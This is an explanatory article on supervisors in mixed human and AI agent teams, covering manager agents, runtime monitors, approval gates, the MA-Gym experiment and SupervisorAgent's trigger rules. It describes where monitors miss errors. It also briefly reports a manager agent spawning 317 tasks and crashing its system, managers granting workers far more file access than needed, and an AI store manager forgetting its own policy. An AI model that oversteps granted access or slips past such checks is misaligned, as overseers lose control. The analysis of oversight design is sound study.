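# Supervisors over mixed teams of people and AI agents

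## What a supervising layer is and what it is not

A supervising layer is the part of a multi-agent AI system that directs, watches or corrects the parts that carry out the work. In these systems, several programs built on language models share a task, sometimes with people. The layer may be a language model, a short piece of ordinary code, or a person with a button to press, and many systems use a mixture. Engineers call all of these supervisors, which makes it hard to tell what a given supervisor does and whether it helps.

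### Agents, tokens and teams

A language model can only produce text. To look something up or change a file, it needs tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs for it. The model writes a call with the necessary parameters, the software executes the call, and the result can go into the model's next prompt (Weber, 2026, *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*). An agent, in the usual sense, is a model running in a loop of this kind. It reasons about the next step, calls a tool, takes in the result (the observation) and repeats this until it judges the task complete. Developers commonly add a stopping rule as well, such as a maximum number of rounds, according to *Building effective agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.

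There is no agreed definition of an agent. Weber counts any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes agents as systems that plan and act over several steps with some independence. This narrower definition is the one that matters for supervision, because there is little to supervise in a component that answers one prompt and stops.

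Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb of three quarters of an English word per token, so a 1,500-word document is roughly 2,000 tokens. Providers charge for each token the model reads or writes.

The context window is all the text a model can refer to when it produces a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory and gives its size as one million tokens for the company's recent models. Instructions, tool definitions, earlier messages and tool results all take up room in it. As the window fills, accuracy and recall fall, which Anthropic calls context rot. Costs also rise, because the model normally reads the whole history at every step. If a tool returns a 2,000-token page at step three of a twenty-step run, the model reads that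 page at each of the seventeen remaining steps, for a total of 34,000 tokens, though providers often charge less for cached text. An agent that pulls in long web pages is therefore likely to cost more and be less accurate.

This is one reason to split work among several agents, since each has its own context window and can return a short finding instead of everything it read. IMDA gives security as another reason, because an organisation can give each agent only the tools and permissions its part of the job requires. *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) distinguishes single-agent from multi-agent systems by the number of control loops. In a single-agent system, one model instance does all the observing, planning and acting in one loop. A multi-agent system has several agents with their own goals, which interact through messages, shared memory or a fixed protocol. That definition does not require anyone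 to be in charge, and in some systems agents coordinate through a shared file store without a supervisor. Weber reports, however, that centrally controlled designs dominated in practice in 2025.

### Four jobs under one name

A supervisor is any layer, whether AI, code or person, that directs, watches or corrects workers but does not do their tasks itself. A worker is an AI agent or a person who carries out an assigned task. Weber similarly distinguishes guardrail agents, which check other agents' inputs and outputs against safety or access rules, because they supervise the task but do not help solve it. Weber treats the agent that plans and delegates as part of the system that solves the task, but it belongs with the supervisors because it determines what the workers do.

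Published work also uses "supervisor" in different ways. In the documentation of LangChain, which makes a framework for building agents, the supervisor is an agent that assigns work and combines the results. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for an agent that watches a team whose work somebody else has organised. Readers need to know which kind of supervisor a study used to interpret a finding such as "the supervisor saved tokens".

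*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its proposal with the goal of writing an updated quarterly report for a client. A small team doing this at a consulting firm might have three workers and a supervisor. A data agent pulls the client's figures for the quarter from a database, a drafting agent turns them into text and charts, and a human analyst interprets the numbers and fits the report to what this client cares about. The supervisor sits above the three workers and answers to the stakeholder, the person whose goal the team serves. In this example, the stakeholder is the partner at the firm who looks after the client and wants the report by Friday.

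A supervisor that plans and assigns work is a manager agent. Masters and colleagues define this role and give a formal model of it. In their definition, a manager agent breaks a goal into tasks, records their dependencies, allocates them to human and AI workers, follows progress, revises the plan and keeps the stakeholder informed. For the client report, it would delay drafting until the figures arrive, assign the interpretation to the analyst, and rearrange the work if the analyst falls ill on Wednesday. In Masters and colleagues' example, the step that customises the report for the client fails a check, and the manager agent stops the run to find another way to finish.

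A runtime monitor works within an existing plan. Lin and colleagues describe theirs as watching the exchanges between agents, tools and memory as they happen, and preventing problems without changing how the workers operate. For example, if the data agent pages through the same query results for the tenth time or returns last quarter's figures, the monitor provides a hint or a corrected result and lets the agent continue.

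A gate permits or refuses an action before it takes effect. In the client report, the obvious place for a gate is just before a person or agent emails the finished document to the client. LangChain's tutorial shows how a person can act as the gate. When a worker calls the email tool, the software pauses the run, saves the state, and waits for the user to approve, edit or reject the call. In the tutorial's example, the user approves a calendar entry unchanged but rewrites the subject line of an email.

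An aggregator merges results. *ORCH* (2026) describes a pure case, in which models from three providers analyse the same question independently and a separate model compares their answers and returns one. The quarterly report needs something closer to editing, because its workers do different things. The draft may present a rise in sales as a trend while the analyst considers it a one-off, and the aggregator has to decide which reading goes to the client. This job fits the definition of a supervisor least well of the four, because an aggregator that only pastes finished sections together is another worker. It supervises to the extent that it decides whose result to use.

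A language model, a piece of code or a person can do any of these jobs, though not equally well. The table shows what each version might look like for the client report. The term "manager agent" applies only when an AI does the planning.

| Job | Language model | Ordinary code | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and assigning | Splits the goal into tasks and picks a worker for each | Sends the same tasks to the same workers every quarter | A project lead draws up the plan |
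| Watching and correcting | Notices that the figures contradict the previous report | Counts repeated tool calls and breaks the loop | The partner follows the log and phones the analyst |
| Permitting or refusing | Reads the outgoing email for confidential material | Withholds the credentials for sending mail | The partner approves the email |
| Merging results | Reconciles the draft with the analyst's commentary | Takes a majority vote where several agents answered one question | An editor settles contradictions |

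Code works well where someone can write the rule in advance. IMDA recommends fixed, system-level controls over prompt instructions for higher-risk actions, and reserves model-based checks for risks that are hard to capture in a fixed rule, such as harmful content. This seems sound, because a model may fail to follow an instruction not to send email, whereas an agent without email credentials cannot send any. People have knowledge of the client that code and model-based checks lack, but they are slow, and IMDA warns that agents act so fast that it is difficult to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm.

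Real systems combine supervisory jobs. LangChain's supervisor assigns tasks and merges the results, and the pause for human approval adds a gate. Lin and colleagues use simple rules to pick the moments that deserve attention and a language model to choose the response.

### Hard cases

A router reads a request and passes it to the right specialist. LangChain describes routing as a preprocessing step, often a single model call or a rule, that typically keeps no history, whereas its supervisor agent keeps context and chooses the next step over many turns. A router that only forwards requests directs work only minimally. It gets no report of whether the specialist succeeded, so it cannot monitor or correct the work, and it makes more sense to count it as infrastructure than as a supervisor. The boundary is not sharp, because LangChain's routers can also split a request among several agents,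 with a further step that combines the answers, and developers can give a router memory, and each of these additions makes it more like a manager agent.

Whether an automated test suite is a tool or a gate depends on who controls what happens after a failure. If a coding agent runs the tests itself, reads the errors and tries again, the suite is a tool and the errors are observations in the agent's own loop. If the tests run outside the agent's control and a failure blocks the change from going live, the suite is a gate made of code. Such a gate has a narrow scope. According to Anthropic's guide, automated tests help verify that code functions, but human review remains crucial for judging whether the solution fits the wider system.

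A worker that checks its own output is not a supervisor. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, treats reflection as an ordinary part of an agent's loop, and *MAS-Orchestra* classes a self-reflecting system as a single agent. The distinction has some practical importance. Anthropic's guide reports that screening for inappropriate requests tends to work better when a separate model instance does it than when one call both answers and screens. This finding is unsurprising, but it rests on a developer's experience and comes without figures. A separate checker can still fail if its instructions are vague, and Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that a verifier with no criteria beyond "check whether this is good" will approve whatever it receives.

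People can do the same. Suppose the partner clicks "approve" on every step of the client report without reading any of it. The organisation chart shows a gate and a responsible human, but there is no supervisor in the functional sense, because nobody is directing, watching or correcting anything. IMDA suggests two measurements that might expose this: how often reviewers reject or change an agent's action, and how long they take to respond. Neither is conclusive alone. A low rejection rate could also mean that the workers rarely make mistakes. Approving a twelve-page draft two seconds after it arrives is stronger evidence that the reviewer didn't read it.

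The definition is hardest to apply to a lead agent that does some of the work itself. The main agent in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, writes code and runs commands, but it also delegates searches and side questions to subagents. It is a supervisor only while it delegates. Labeling it permanently as a supervisor or a worker would hide the fact that nothing in this arrangement supervises the code it writes itself.

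### Why add the layer, and where the people stand

Teams usually add a supervisor to reduce errors, repeated work and cost. If the data agent fetches data for the wrong quarter, the mistake goes into a chart, then into the paragraph about the chart, then into the analyst's advice. Lin and colleagues describe the general pattern: a false statement enters a shared memory and misleads every agent that later relies on it. Anthropic notes that agents without coordination may also investigate the same lead twice. An agent stuck in a loop or overloaded with long web pages wastes tokens. However, a supervisor that runs on a language model also uses tokens and can make mistakes.

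The layer also changes the position of the people responsible for the result, which the literature describes with two terms also used in the debate about weapons. In 2012 Human Rights Watch distinguished robots that can use force only on a human command (human in the loop) from robots that select and attack targets while an operator watches and can override them (human on the loop). In office work, a decision with a human in the loop waits for approval, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead unless someone steps in.

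The European Union's expert group on AI, as quoted in *Human Agency and Oversight*, draws the line differently. It defined human in the loop as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, and added that this is often neither possible nor desirable. A partner who could stop any step of the client report but lets them all run is in the loop by this definition, but on the loop by the Human Rights Watch test. The Human Rights Watch test is stricter and more useful, because a power to intervene is easy to build and neglect when nobody has to use it.

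Masters and colleagues want manager agents to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where the stakeholder keeps control of the goals and oversight while the manager agent handles the operational detail. They expect large productivity gains from this. The analyst is a worker, and doing a share of the work gives the analyst no authority over the data agent, the drafting agent or the supervisor, so a team can include people at every stage and still have no human in the loop.

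DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop*, which is about military AI, that the vocabulary suited simpler, linear systems and is no longer useful now that systems are more complex. This is partly right, because a team of agents makes many kinds of decisions at once and no single label covers them all. But the terms still work when applied to individual actions rather than whole systems. Dayos, a software company whose case IMDA describes, sorts its internal IT requests this way. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, apart from an audit of a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as corrections to how systems exchange data, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it before anything runs. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

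## Manager agents that assign work to people and AI agents

A manager agent has the broadest job of any supervisor because it decides who does what and can change those decisions during the work. Masters and colleagues at the London company DeepFlow group its duties into five capabilities: structuring the work, assigning workers, monitoring, re-planning and communicating with the stakeholder. Structuring the work well matters a great deal, since a manager cannot assign, monitor or reschedule a task it never listed.

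### Workflow management as a game

Masters and colleagues model this job as a partially observable stochastic game. In mathematics, a game is a situation in which several decision-makers, possibly with different goals, jointly determine the outcome. This one is stochastic because chance affects the outcome (a task might take one hour or three), and partially observable because no participant sees everything. The game has seven components, ⟨I, S, b⁰, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}⟩, where the subscript i means that each agent has its own version.

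| Symbol | Component | In the quarterly report |
|---|---|---|
| I | The agents: one manager and its workers, human or AI | The manager agent, the data agent, the drafting agent and the analyst |
| S | All the states the project can be in | Everything from "nothing started" to "report sent" |
| b⁰ | Probabilities of the possible starting states | The analyst may or may not be free on the first morning |
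| Aᵢ | The actions open to agent i | The manager can assign a task, and the data agent can query the database |
| Oᵢ | What agent i can observe | The analyst sees the figures but not the drafting agent's log |
| P | Probabilities of the next state and observations, given the current state and everyone's actions | A database query usually succeeds and sometimes times out |
| Rᵢ | The reward of agent i, a number for how well things go by that agent's own standards | The analyst has other clients to serve |

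A state is a snapshot of the whole project, s = ⟨G, W, C, X, U⟩. G is the task graph, whose nodes are tasks (each with a status, an owner and progress to date) and whose arrows show which tasks depend on the results of which others. W is the set of workers, with their capabilities, current assignments, availability and cost. C holds all the messages so far, and X holds the artifacts (documents, code and other files) that the tasks have produced. U is the set of weights the stakeholder puts on things like speed, quality and cost. These weights can change during the project.

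Some of the manager's actions only gather information, such as Inspect, which opens a task's log and outputs. Others change the graph by adding, removing or splitting tasks, or by changing the links between them. The manager uses the remaining actions to work with people and AI agents, such as AssignTask to give them tasks and SendMessage to give guidance or ask for an update. Workers can only use their tools and ask for clarification.

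The manager sees the graph, basic information about the workers and the messages. It may not see the stakeholder's weights, the contents of the files or the workers' detailed logs, so it can know that the analyst's task is unfinished without knowing why. A worker may see only its own tasks, messages and files.

The manager's reward depends on the stakeholder's weights. It is mainly a final reward for completing the project successfully, which the designer can adjust for time, cost and quality, minus penalties for broken constraints. The manager must always meet hard constraints but can break soft ones and take a penalty. For the client report, "the analyst interprets the figures" might be a hard constraint and "no more than twelve pages" a soft one.

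A worker's reward might depend only on finishing its own tasks on time. If the workers are AI agents, a designer could give them all the manager's reward, which reduces the model to a purely cooperative one called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Nobody can set a human analyst's reward this way. The analyst has other clients, wants evenings free, and may have a reason to quote four hours for a three-hour job. A manager that assumed a common goal would accept the estimate and expect work to start on assignment. If the model includes separate rewards, the manager can predict a late start and plan around it.

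The best policy for the manager then depends on how the workers behave. If the designer knows the range of possible behaviours, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward against them. This definition suits AI workers with a fixed design. People adapt to their manager, so for them Masters and colleagues use the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Some equilibria are poor. For example, if the analyst answers only the third reminder, the manager always sends three. Neither gains by changing alone, but both might prefer one reminder and a prompt answer. To exclude such cases, Masters and colleagues also require Pareto optimality, which means that no other set of policies would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off.

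These conditions are demanding and can't always both be met. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, for example, no outcome meets both, because the only equilibrium leaves both players worse off than cooperation would. The concept gives researchers a clear target, but it doesn't include a method for building a manager.

### The quarterly report, step by step

Suppose work on the client report starts at nine on Thursday morning. The manager splits the task "write the quarterly report" into four linked tasks. It assigns the figures to the data agent, which adds a spreadsheet to the artifacts an hour later. It then assigns the charts and the final text to the drafting agent, and the interpretation to the analyst, who is busy with another client until two o'clock. The graph lists the interpretation as assigned but not started, and the manager cannot see why, because the analyst's work for the other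 client is not part of the project.

A task can start once its worker is free and all the tasks it depends on have finished. Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *OrchBench*, a benchmark that scores plans in simulation without running any workers, write this as s_v = max(c_a, max f_u). Here s_v is the start time of task v, c_a is the time at which its worker a becomes free, and f_u is the finishing time of each task u that v needs. Applied to the report, the rule gives this schedule:

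| Task | Worker | Needs | Worker free from | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch figures | Data agent | Nothing | 9:00 | 9:00 | 10:00 |
| Draw charts | Drafting agent | Figures | 9:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 |
| Interpret figures | Analyst | Figures | 14:00 | 14:00 | 17:00 |
| Write final text | Drafting agent | Charts, interpretation | 11:00 | 17:00 | 18:00 |

The longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, runs from the figures through the interpretation to the final text and contains five hours of work. Extra agents cannot deliver the report faster than that. The report takes nine hours because the figures wait four hours for the analyst. The drafting agent is idle from eleven until five, so a second drafting agent would save no time.

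In step five, the manager messages the analyst and learns about the two o'clock start. If the manager deleted the link between the interpretation and the final text, the drafting agent could finish at noon instead of six, but the hard constraint rules that out. The manager could look for another analyst, ask the partner to free this one, or tell the partner to expect the report at six. The last option is probably right, since the deadline is Friday.

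An arrow in the graph also means that information is handed over. In OrchBench, when two linked tasks belong to different agents, the planner must specify how much of the first result to pass on, and the simulator halves the quality of any result that the plan fails to pass on. Ren and colleagues tested plans for workflows of up to 1,000 subtasks and found that preserving important information mattered more than adding agents. In the client report, even with a perfect schedule, the final text could call a one-off sale a trend if the analyst's comment never reached the drafting agent. OrchBench's scores correlated at 0.82 with the quality of real runs, but this figure is based on six models and drops to 0.42 without one of them.

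### Teams that have never worked together

A manager agent's work is harder when it has not practised with its team. In an office, people join, leave and fall ill, and an AI worker may run on a different model next month. Researchers use the term ad hoc teamwork for cooperating with teammates without prior coordination, such as joint training. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) credits Bowling and McCracken with introducing the problem in 2005, and Stone and colleagues with defining it formally in 2010. A manager agent has to work out a newcomer's skills, reliability and intentions from a few interactions and delegate accordingly.

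Language models can do some of this in simple settings. In *ReCollab* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025), a language model classified partners in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked from short records of their behaviour. The model adapted better when it could also look up examples of earlier play. But Overcooked produces a steady stream of behaviour to learn from, whereas an analyst might hand in two or three pieces of work a week.

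Another approach is to make the plan independent of the team. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), a planner breaks up the task and decides how workers should handle each piece, for example alone, by debate or with a reviewer. A separate component, the matcher, then picks the workers. An organisation can add or remove workers without retraining the planner, so replacing an analyst would not change the plan for the client report, though a person or system would still have to assess how good the replacement is.

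### The MA-Gym experiment

Masters and colleagues built an open-source simulator, Manager Agent Gym (MA-Gym), to test manager agents on all of these problems together. It contains 20 workflows from fields such as law, finance and marketing, including a product recall, a banking licence application and a university accreditation. Each workflow begins with a task graph and a team, and the team changes on a schedule. In a contract negotiation, for example, a lawyer joins at about step 25 and a paralegal leaves at about step 60. In some workflows the stakeholder's priorities also change, usually from speed to quality to compliance, when the manager has used about one third and then two thirds of its allowed actions.

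DeepFlow's *Technical Architecture* sets out a fixed order for each step. The manager observes the project and takes one action. All assigned tasks whose prerequisites are complete then run in parallel, the software updates the state, and evaluators score it. The human workers are also software. DeepFlow's *Comprehensive Library Documentation* describes these "mock humans" as simulations with noise and limited capacity, each with an availability schedule, a list of skills and an hourly rate.

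The experiment compared three managers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. For the random manager, the software picked a type of action at random and the model filled in the details. The step-by-step manager reasoned in writing before choosing each action from the full list of 16. The assign-all manager read the initial graph, gave each task to the worker whose skills seemed to fit best, and did no further planning. Masters and colleagues ran every workflow with five random seeds and allowed at most 100 manager actions per run.

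Goal completion measures how much of the required output exists at the end of the run. Each workflow has 10 to 25 deliverables, worth from 3 points for supporting ones to 18 for the most critical, and a language model grades them. Constraint adherence falls with each breach of a soft constraint. Breaking a hard constraint ends the run and reduces this score to zero. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

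| Manager | Goal completion | Constraint adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.135 ± 0.098 | 0.432 ± 0.095 |
| Step by step | 0.313 ± 0.187 | 0.589 ± 0.140 |
| Assign all at the start | 0.502 ± 0.209 | 0.475 ± 0.080 |

The step-by-step manager was also slow. Its projects took 46.9 simulated hours on average, against 2.7 for the random manager, but the random manager completed 0% of its tasks. Masters and colleagues attribute the delays to human work holding up the tasks after it, as in the client report. Assigning all the tasks at the start cut the running time in 16 of the 20 workflows, by 82.9 hours in the marketing campaign and 68.3 hours in a software sales negotiation.

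Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the kind of work. On projects with many tasks, such as launching an airline route or a marketing campaign, the assign-all manager led by 0.373 on goal completion. In work heavy on documentation and audits, the step-by-step manager kept a clear lead on constraint adherence, 0.579 to 0.419.

Masters and colleagues then repeated the step-by-step runs with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without GPT-5's training in reasoning. The two models assigned tasks at similar rates but otherwise managed very differently. GPT-5 split tasks 217 times and added 234 links between them, compared with 15 and 9 for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 sent 509 messages and chose to do nothing 107 times, compared with 213 and 12 for GPT-5. GPT-5 completed more of the goals, although it rarely scored above 0.6 to 0.7 on any workflow. The two models hardly differed in how well they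 followed constraints or communicated with the stakeholder.

Masters and colleagues credit the reasoning training for GPT-5's better planning. That is plausible, but the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause. GPT-5 restructured the plan more than GPT-4.1 and did better, but in the main experiment the manager that never restructured anything did best. Frequent restructuring may be a sign of a more capable model rather than the reason for its higher score.

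### Why assigning everything at once might have worked

If the ± figures describe variation across the 20 workflows, the assign-all manager's lead in goal completion is about three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The step-by-step manager's lead in constraint adherence is about as reliable. Which manager is better therefore depends on what the stakeholder wants. In a simple weighted average of the two scores, assigning everything at the start scores higher if goal completion gets more than about 38% of the weight. Few banks would accept such an average for a licence application, where breaking a single rule can cause the whole application to fail.

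Masters and colleagues conclude that managerial interventions can do harm. One reason may be that, under the simulator's rules, a task cannot start without a worker even if everything it needs is ready, and the step-by-step manager normally assigns only one task per step. In the published log of a GPT-5 manager working on a bank's capital report, 24 of the first 30 actions were single assignments. GPT-5 also tended to add links between tasks, and under the start-time rule an extra prerequisite can delay a task but never make it start earlier.

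Part of the penalty for active management therefore seems to come from handing out work slowly. A manager that assigned everything at the start and then intervened only when something went wrong might achieve both the better completion score and the better constraint score. This is a guess, because the experiment didn't include such a manager, but the design seems more sensible to try than either of the two tested.

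Over-management also occurs outside MA-Gym. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) had one model manage others on coding work. An early version of the manager created 317 exploration tasks for a single issue and crashed the system. The developers then capped exploration at three tasks per round because they had found that more than three or four rarely changed the plan. Re-planning can slow work even when ordinary code does it. In *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits*, Mortezaagha and Rahgozar (2026) used a constraint solver to schedule tasks among language models. The work finished 24.6 seconds sooner when the solver set the schedule once than when it re-planned along the way, with no detectable difference in cost.

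These results don't establish that a manager should leave its team alone after the first morning. The cap of 100 actions per run could have distorted them by stopping the step-by-step manager before its closer management helped, though the effect was probably minor. The published counts for GPT-5 total about 3,850 actions, or 39 per run if they cover all 100 runs. The list may be incomplete, because it has no separate line for looking up idle workers, but it suggests that many runs ended well before the cap.

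The timing of the disruptions probably mattered more. In the code that DeepFlow documents, a step appears to end only when the tasks running in it have finished. A fully assigned project would then need roughly as many steps as there are tasks in its longest chain. Team members were scheduled to leave between steps 25 and 65, so a project whose longest chain had ten tasks could be over before anybody left or the stakeholder's priorities changed. If so, the assign-all manager avoided many of the events that an active manager is meant to handle.

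The way MA-Gym simulates people is a larger gap. *Human Tool* (2026), which proposes a way for AI systems to call on people, lists variable delays, refusal, negotiation and cognitive limits as what sets people apart from other resources. MA-Gym's mock humans have noise, schedules and limited capacity, but the documented settings have no option for refusing a task or negotiating over it. An upfront plan looks better when everyone accepts their assignment. The five metrics also don't cover blame, privacy or fairness, which Masters and colleagues raise as concerns for human workers.

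In August 2026, Luna, an AI manager running on Anthropic's Claude models at a San Francisco shop, recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna had given repeated warnings, and that humans reviewed and carried out the decision. But *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten a policy it had written. One shop is weak evidence, but simulated projects that average 47 hours are unlikely to show whether a manager remembers its own rules over 23 shifts.

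There are also reasons to doubt the grading. One rubric gives up to 18 points for an "operational" brand-tracking framework but accepts documentation of its parts as proof. The random manager scored 0.135 on goal completion while completing 0% of its tasks, which suggests that the grader gave credit for very little. The step-by-step manager completed 80% of its tasks but scored only 0.313, so finishing tasks was evidently not the same as producing useful deliverables. One rule in the communication score awards max(0, 10 − m) points for m messages from the manager. Because the whole score drops to zero if the manager never contacts the stakeholder, a manager does best under this rule by sending exactly one message.

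### Newer managers and fixed plans

Tests from 2026 use stronger models, and one of them supports the opposite conclusion. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of carrying out 650 business procedures under 3,220 sets of conditions. In one, a model wrote the complete workflow in advance, and software executed it without further model calls. In the other, the model chose each action after seeing the result of the last. Working step by step was more accurate for every model, though the gap shrank from 40.67 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 8.53 for Claude Opus 5 with reasoning on. For the three models in the paper's cost comparison, the step-by-step method also took 23.2 times as many model calls.

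The two findings are compatible because the plans need different amounts of detail. An AgentOrch plan must specify every tool call and all the data passed between calls, and a single wrong reference can make it invalid. When three of the models revised their plans after a trial run, 92.6% of the improvement came from turning invalid workflows into valid ones. An assign-all plan in MA-Gym only matches tasks to workers, who can interpret loose wording. Planning everything at the start is therefore likely to work better with capable workers, especially experienced analysts, than with software that follows instructions literally.

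The closest successor to MA-Gym is *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 41 scenarios and 258 rounds of questions. Files change between some of the rounds. The manager can read only text and can open only part of the workspace, so it has to create AI workers and delegate to them. Every manager uses the same worker models. A program checks the answers, which avoids the doubts about using a language model as judge. Claude Fable 5 passed 192 of the 258 rounds and GPT-5.5 passed 164. These scores cannot be compared with MA-Gym's because the tasks are different and no real or simulated people take part.

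Xiong and colleagues also measured how carefully the managers granted access to files. With every model, workers opened on average fewer than half of the files their manager had made available. Such managers expose far more material than the work requires, which increases the damage a worker can do if it goes wrong. Paying for a better manager helped only modestly. Claude Fable 5 cost $92.80 per run and scored 60.0 on a combined measure of correct answers and careful management, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 46.4 for $1.70. The benchmark varies only the manager's model, so it does not show whether any of these managers would have done better by assigning everything at the start.

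## Where a runtime monitor watches and how it steps in

A runtime monitor intervenes only when a step looks wrong or wasteful, and leaves the planning to others. The hard part is choosing which steps to review, because a language model that reviewed every step could easily use more tokens than it saved. SupervisorAgent, which Lin and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, chooses them with a few simple rules and calls a model only when one of the rules applies.

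Lin and colleagues developed it mainly on Smolagent, a lightweight framework for building agents, with a manager agent that sends search agents to find information. Their main test was GAIA, which Princeton University's *GAIA Benchmark* describes as 450 questions with unambiguous answers at three levels of difficulty. The questions often require several web searches, so a run can go wrong at many steps.

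### Three places where errors pass on

Lin and colleagues watch three kinds of interaction point, where a worker exchanges something with another worker, a tool or a memory store. A mistake in one agent's reasoning does little harm until something else relies on it, which happens at these points.

In a handoff between two agents, one agent's output becomes the other's input. If the data agent in the client report writes that sales rose by 14% when its table shows 4%, the drafting agent can't check the number because it receives the sentence without the table. Having agents return short findings saves a lot of context but has this drawback.

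Tools are the main source of information from outside the system, and that information can be wrong, irrelevant or out of date. An agent that reasons well can still reach a wrong conclusion if its copy of a database is months old. Tool results can also be so long that the agent misses the important line, for example among the menus and scripts of a web page.

Errors in memory can last the longest. An agent may correctly note that a client's financial year ends in December, but if the client later changes that date, every run after the change starts from a false premise. The run that produced the note is already over, so in a monitor's view of the current run, the agent appears to be using its memory normally.

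SupervisorAgent gets all this from the framework's record of each step, which contains the worker's reasoning, its tool calls, the result and any error. The monitor is a callback, a function that the framework runs automatically whenever it makes a record, so developers can add the monitor without rewriting the workers.

Because the record includes the tool's result, the monitor can check a call only after it has run, when an email, for example, has already been sent. *PowerDAG* (2026), a system for analysing electricity distribution grids, compares each proposed tool call with a list of prerequisites before the call runs. SupervisorAgent can change the information a worker relies on after a step, but it cannot undo the step, so a team that sends documents to clients would still need a check before sending them.

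A monitor can also check only some of the steps. *AgentSoV* (2026) picks which stages to measure, within a budget, to separate as many possible sources of trouble as it can. In the client report, a sensible first choice would be to check the figures before they go to the drafting agent and the analyst. If the figures are right at that stage, any wrong number in the final text must have come from later work.

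### Handoffs to and from people

Lin and colleagues' scheme has no interaction point for people, but developers could fit a person in as a tool or as another agent. If the drafting agent asks the analyst a question through a function call, the answer comes back as a tool result. If the analyst comments in a shared channel, the comment looks like a message from another agent.

In both cases the monitor has much less to check than with an AI worker, which leaves a record of its reasoning and tool calls at every step. The analyst leaves only a reply, a timestamp and perhaps an attachment. A monitor could check whether the request to the analyst included the right spreadsheet and a clear question. When the reply arrives, it could check whether the reply answers that question, whether its numbers match the spreadsheet, and later whether the drafting agent used it. It could not check how carefully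 the analyst studied the figures, and it would miss anything the analyst told the partner by phone.

SupervisorAgent's rules would handle some of these exchanges badly. An agent that checks five times for a reply looks stuck in a loop, even though it is right to wait. A two-word approval raises no alarm, even if the analyst never opened the file. If the analyst sends a long memo, the monitor may shorten it before the drafting agent reads it. For plain text, the monitor is instructed to make descriptive sentences more direct and remove filler words, so "Probably a one-off, though I'd want to see October first" could easily become "one-off sale". An expert's hedges carry information, so a mixed team should probably keep the monitor from rewriting people's messages and let it add a note instead.

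SupervisorAgent also has no intervention that hands a problem to a person. In *AgentChemist* (2026), a robotic platform for chemistry experiments, by contrast, the monitoring agent records an anomaly and sends it to the planner, which informs the user and waits for new instructions. This is slow, but it is easy to see why someone would want it in a laboratory, or when a report with two contradictory sales figures is about to reach a client.

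### The trigger

The trigger is ordinary code. Lin and colleagues describe four checks, which run in a fixed order until one of them applies.

The first check looks for a finished report from a sub-agent, identified by a marker for the summary of work. The second looks for an explicit error, such as a tool failure or a crash in the worker's code, but skips known minor failures that the worker can handle alone. The third looks for inefficiency, meaning too many steps on one sub-task or a loop of repeated actions. The last measures the length of the result. If no check applies, the step goes through and no supervising model runs.

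For GAIA, the inefficiency check applies at every eighth step and after five repeated calls, and a result counts as too long above 3,000 characters, or roughly 500 English words. Lin and colleagues used tighter settings on most of their other benchmarks, such as every four steps and three repeated calls for mathematics problems, but kept the same length limit for all of them. When they tried other length limits on a subset of GAIA, performance peaked slightly at 1,000 and at 5,000 characters, and they chose 3,000 as a compromise.

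The algorithm printed in the paper differs from this description. It has no check for finished reports and no exemption for minor errors. It detects loops by comparing only the tool calls, although the text defines a loop as identical actions with identical results. The text's mention of excessive step counts suggests a limit, but the algorithm applies the check every eight steps, whether or not anything seems wrong.

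An invented trace shows where these differences matter. In it, the data agent has to fetch the client's third-quarter sales. The trace assumes that each agent's steps count separately and that the code stops at the first check that applies.

| Step | What happens | Check that applies, as described in the text | Check that applies, as printed in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The query fails because a column does not exist | Error | Error |
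| 2 | A new query returns the first page of second-quarter sales, 1,100 characters | None | None |
| 3–6 | The agent calls "next page" four times and gets 1,100 new characters each time | None | None |
| 7 | It calls "next page" a fifth time | None, because the pages differ | Inefficiency |
| 8 | It opens a press release of 9,000 characters | Inefficiency | Inefficiency |
| 9 | It opens another press release of 9,000 characters | Overlong result | Overlong result |
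| Handover | The manager agent receives a report of 6,000 characters | Finished report | Overlong result |

The worst mistake in this run is at step 2, where the agent gets the wrong quarter's figures and neither version reacts. The supervisor may still catch the mistake when a later check calls it in, because it can then read the task and the recent steps, but that would be luck. If the second-quarter table had fitted on one page, the agent could have finished in three steps, with no check on the wrong figures until it handed over its report.

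The two press releases show a side effect of the fixed order. The second reaches the agent shortened, but the first passes at full length because it happens to arrive at step 8, where the inefficiency check comes first, and shortening is not an allowed response to inefficiency. Letting two checks apply to the same step would be an easy fix.

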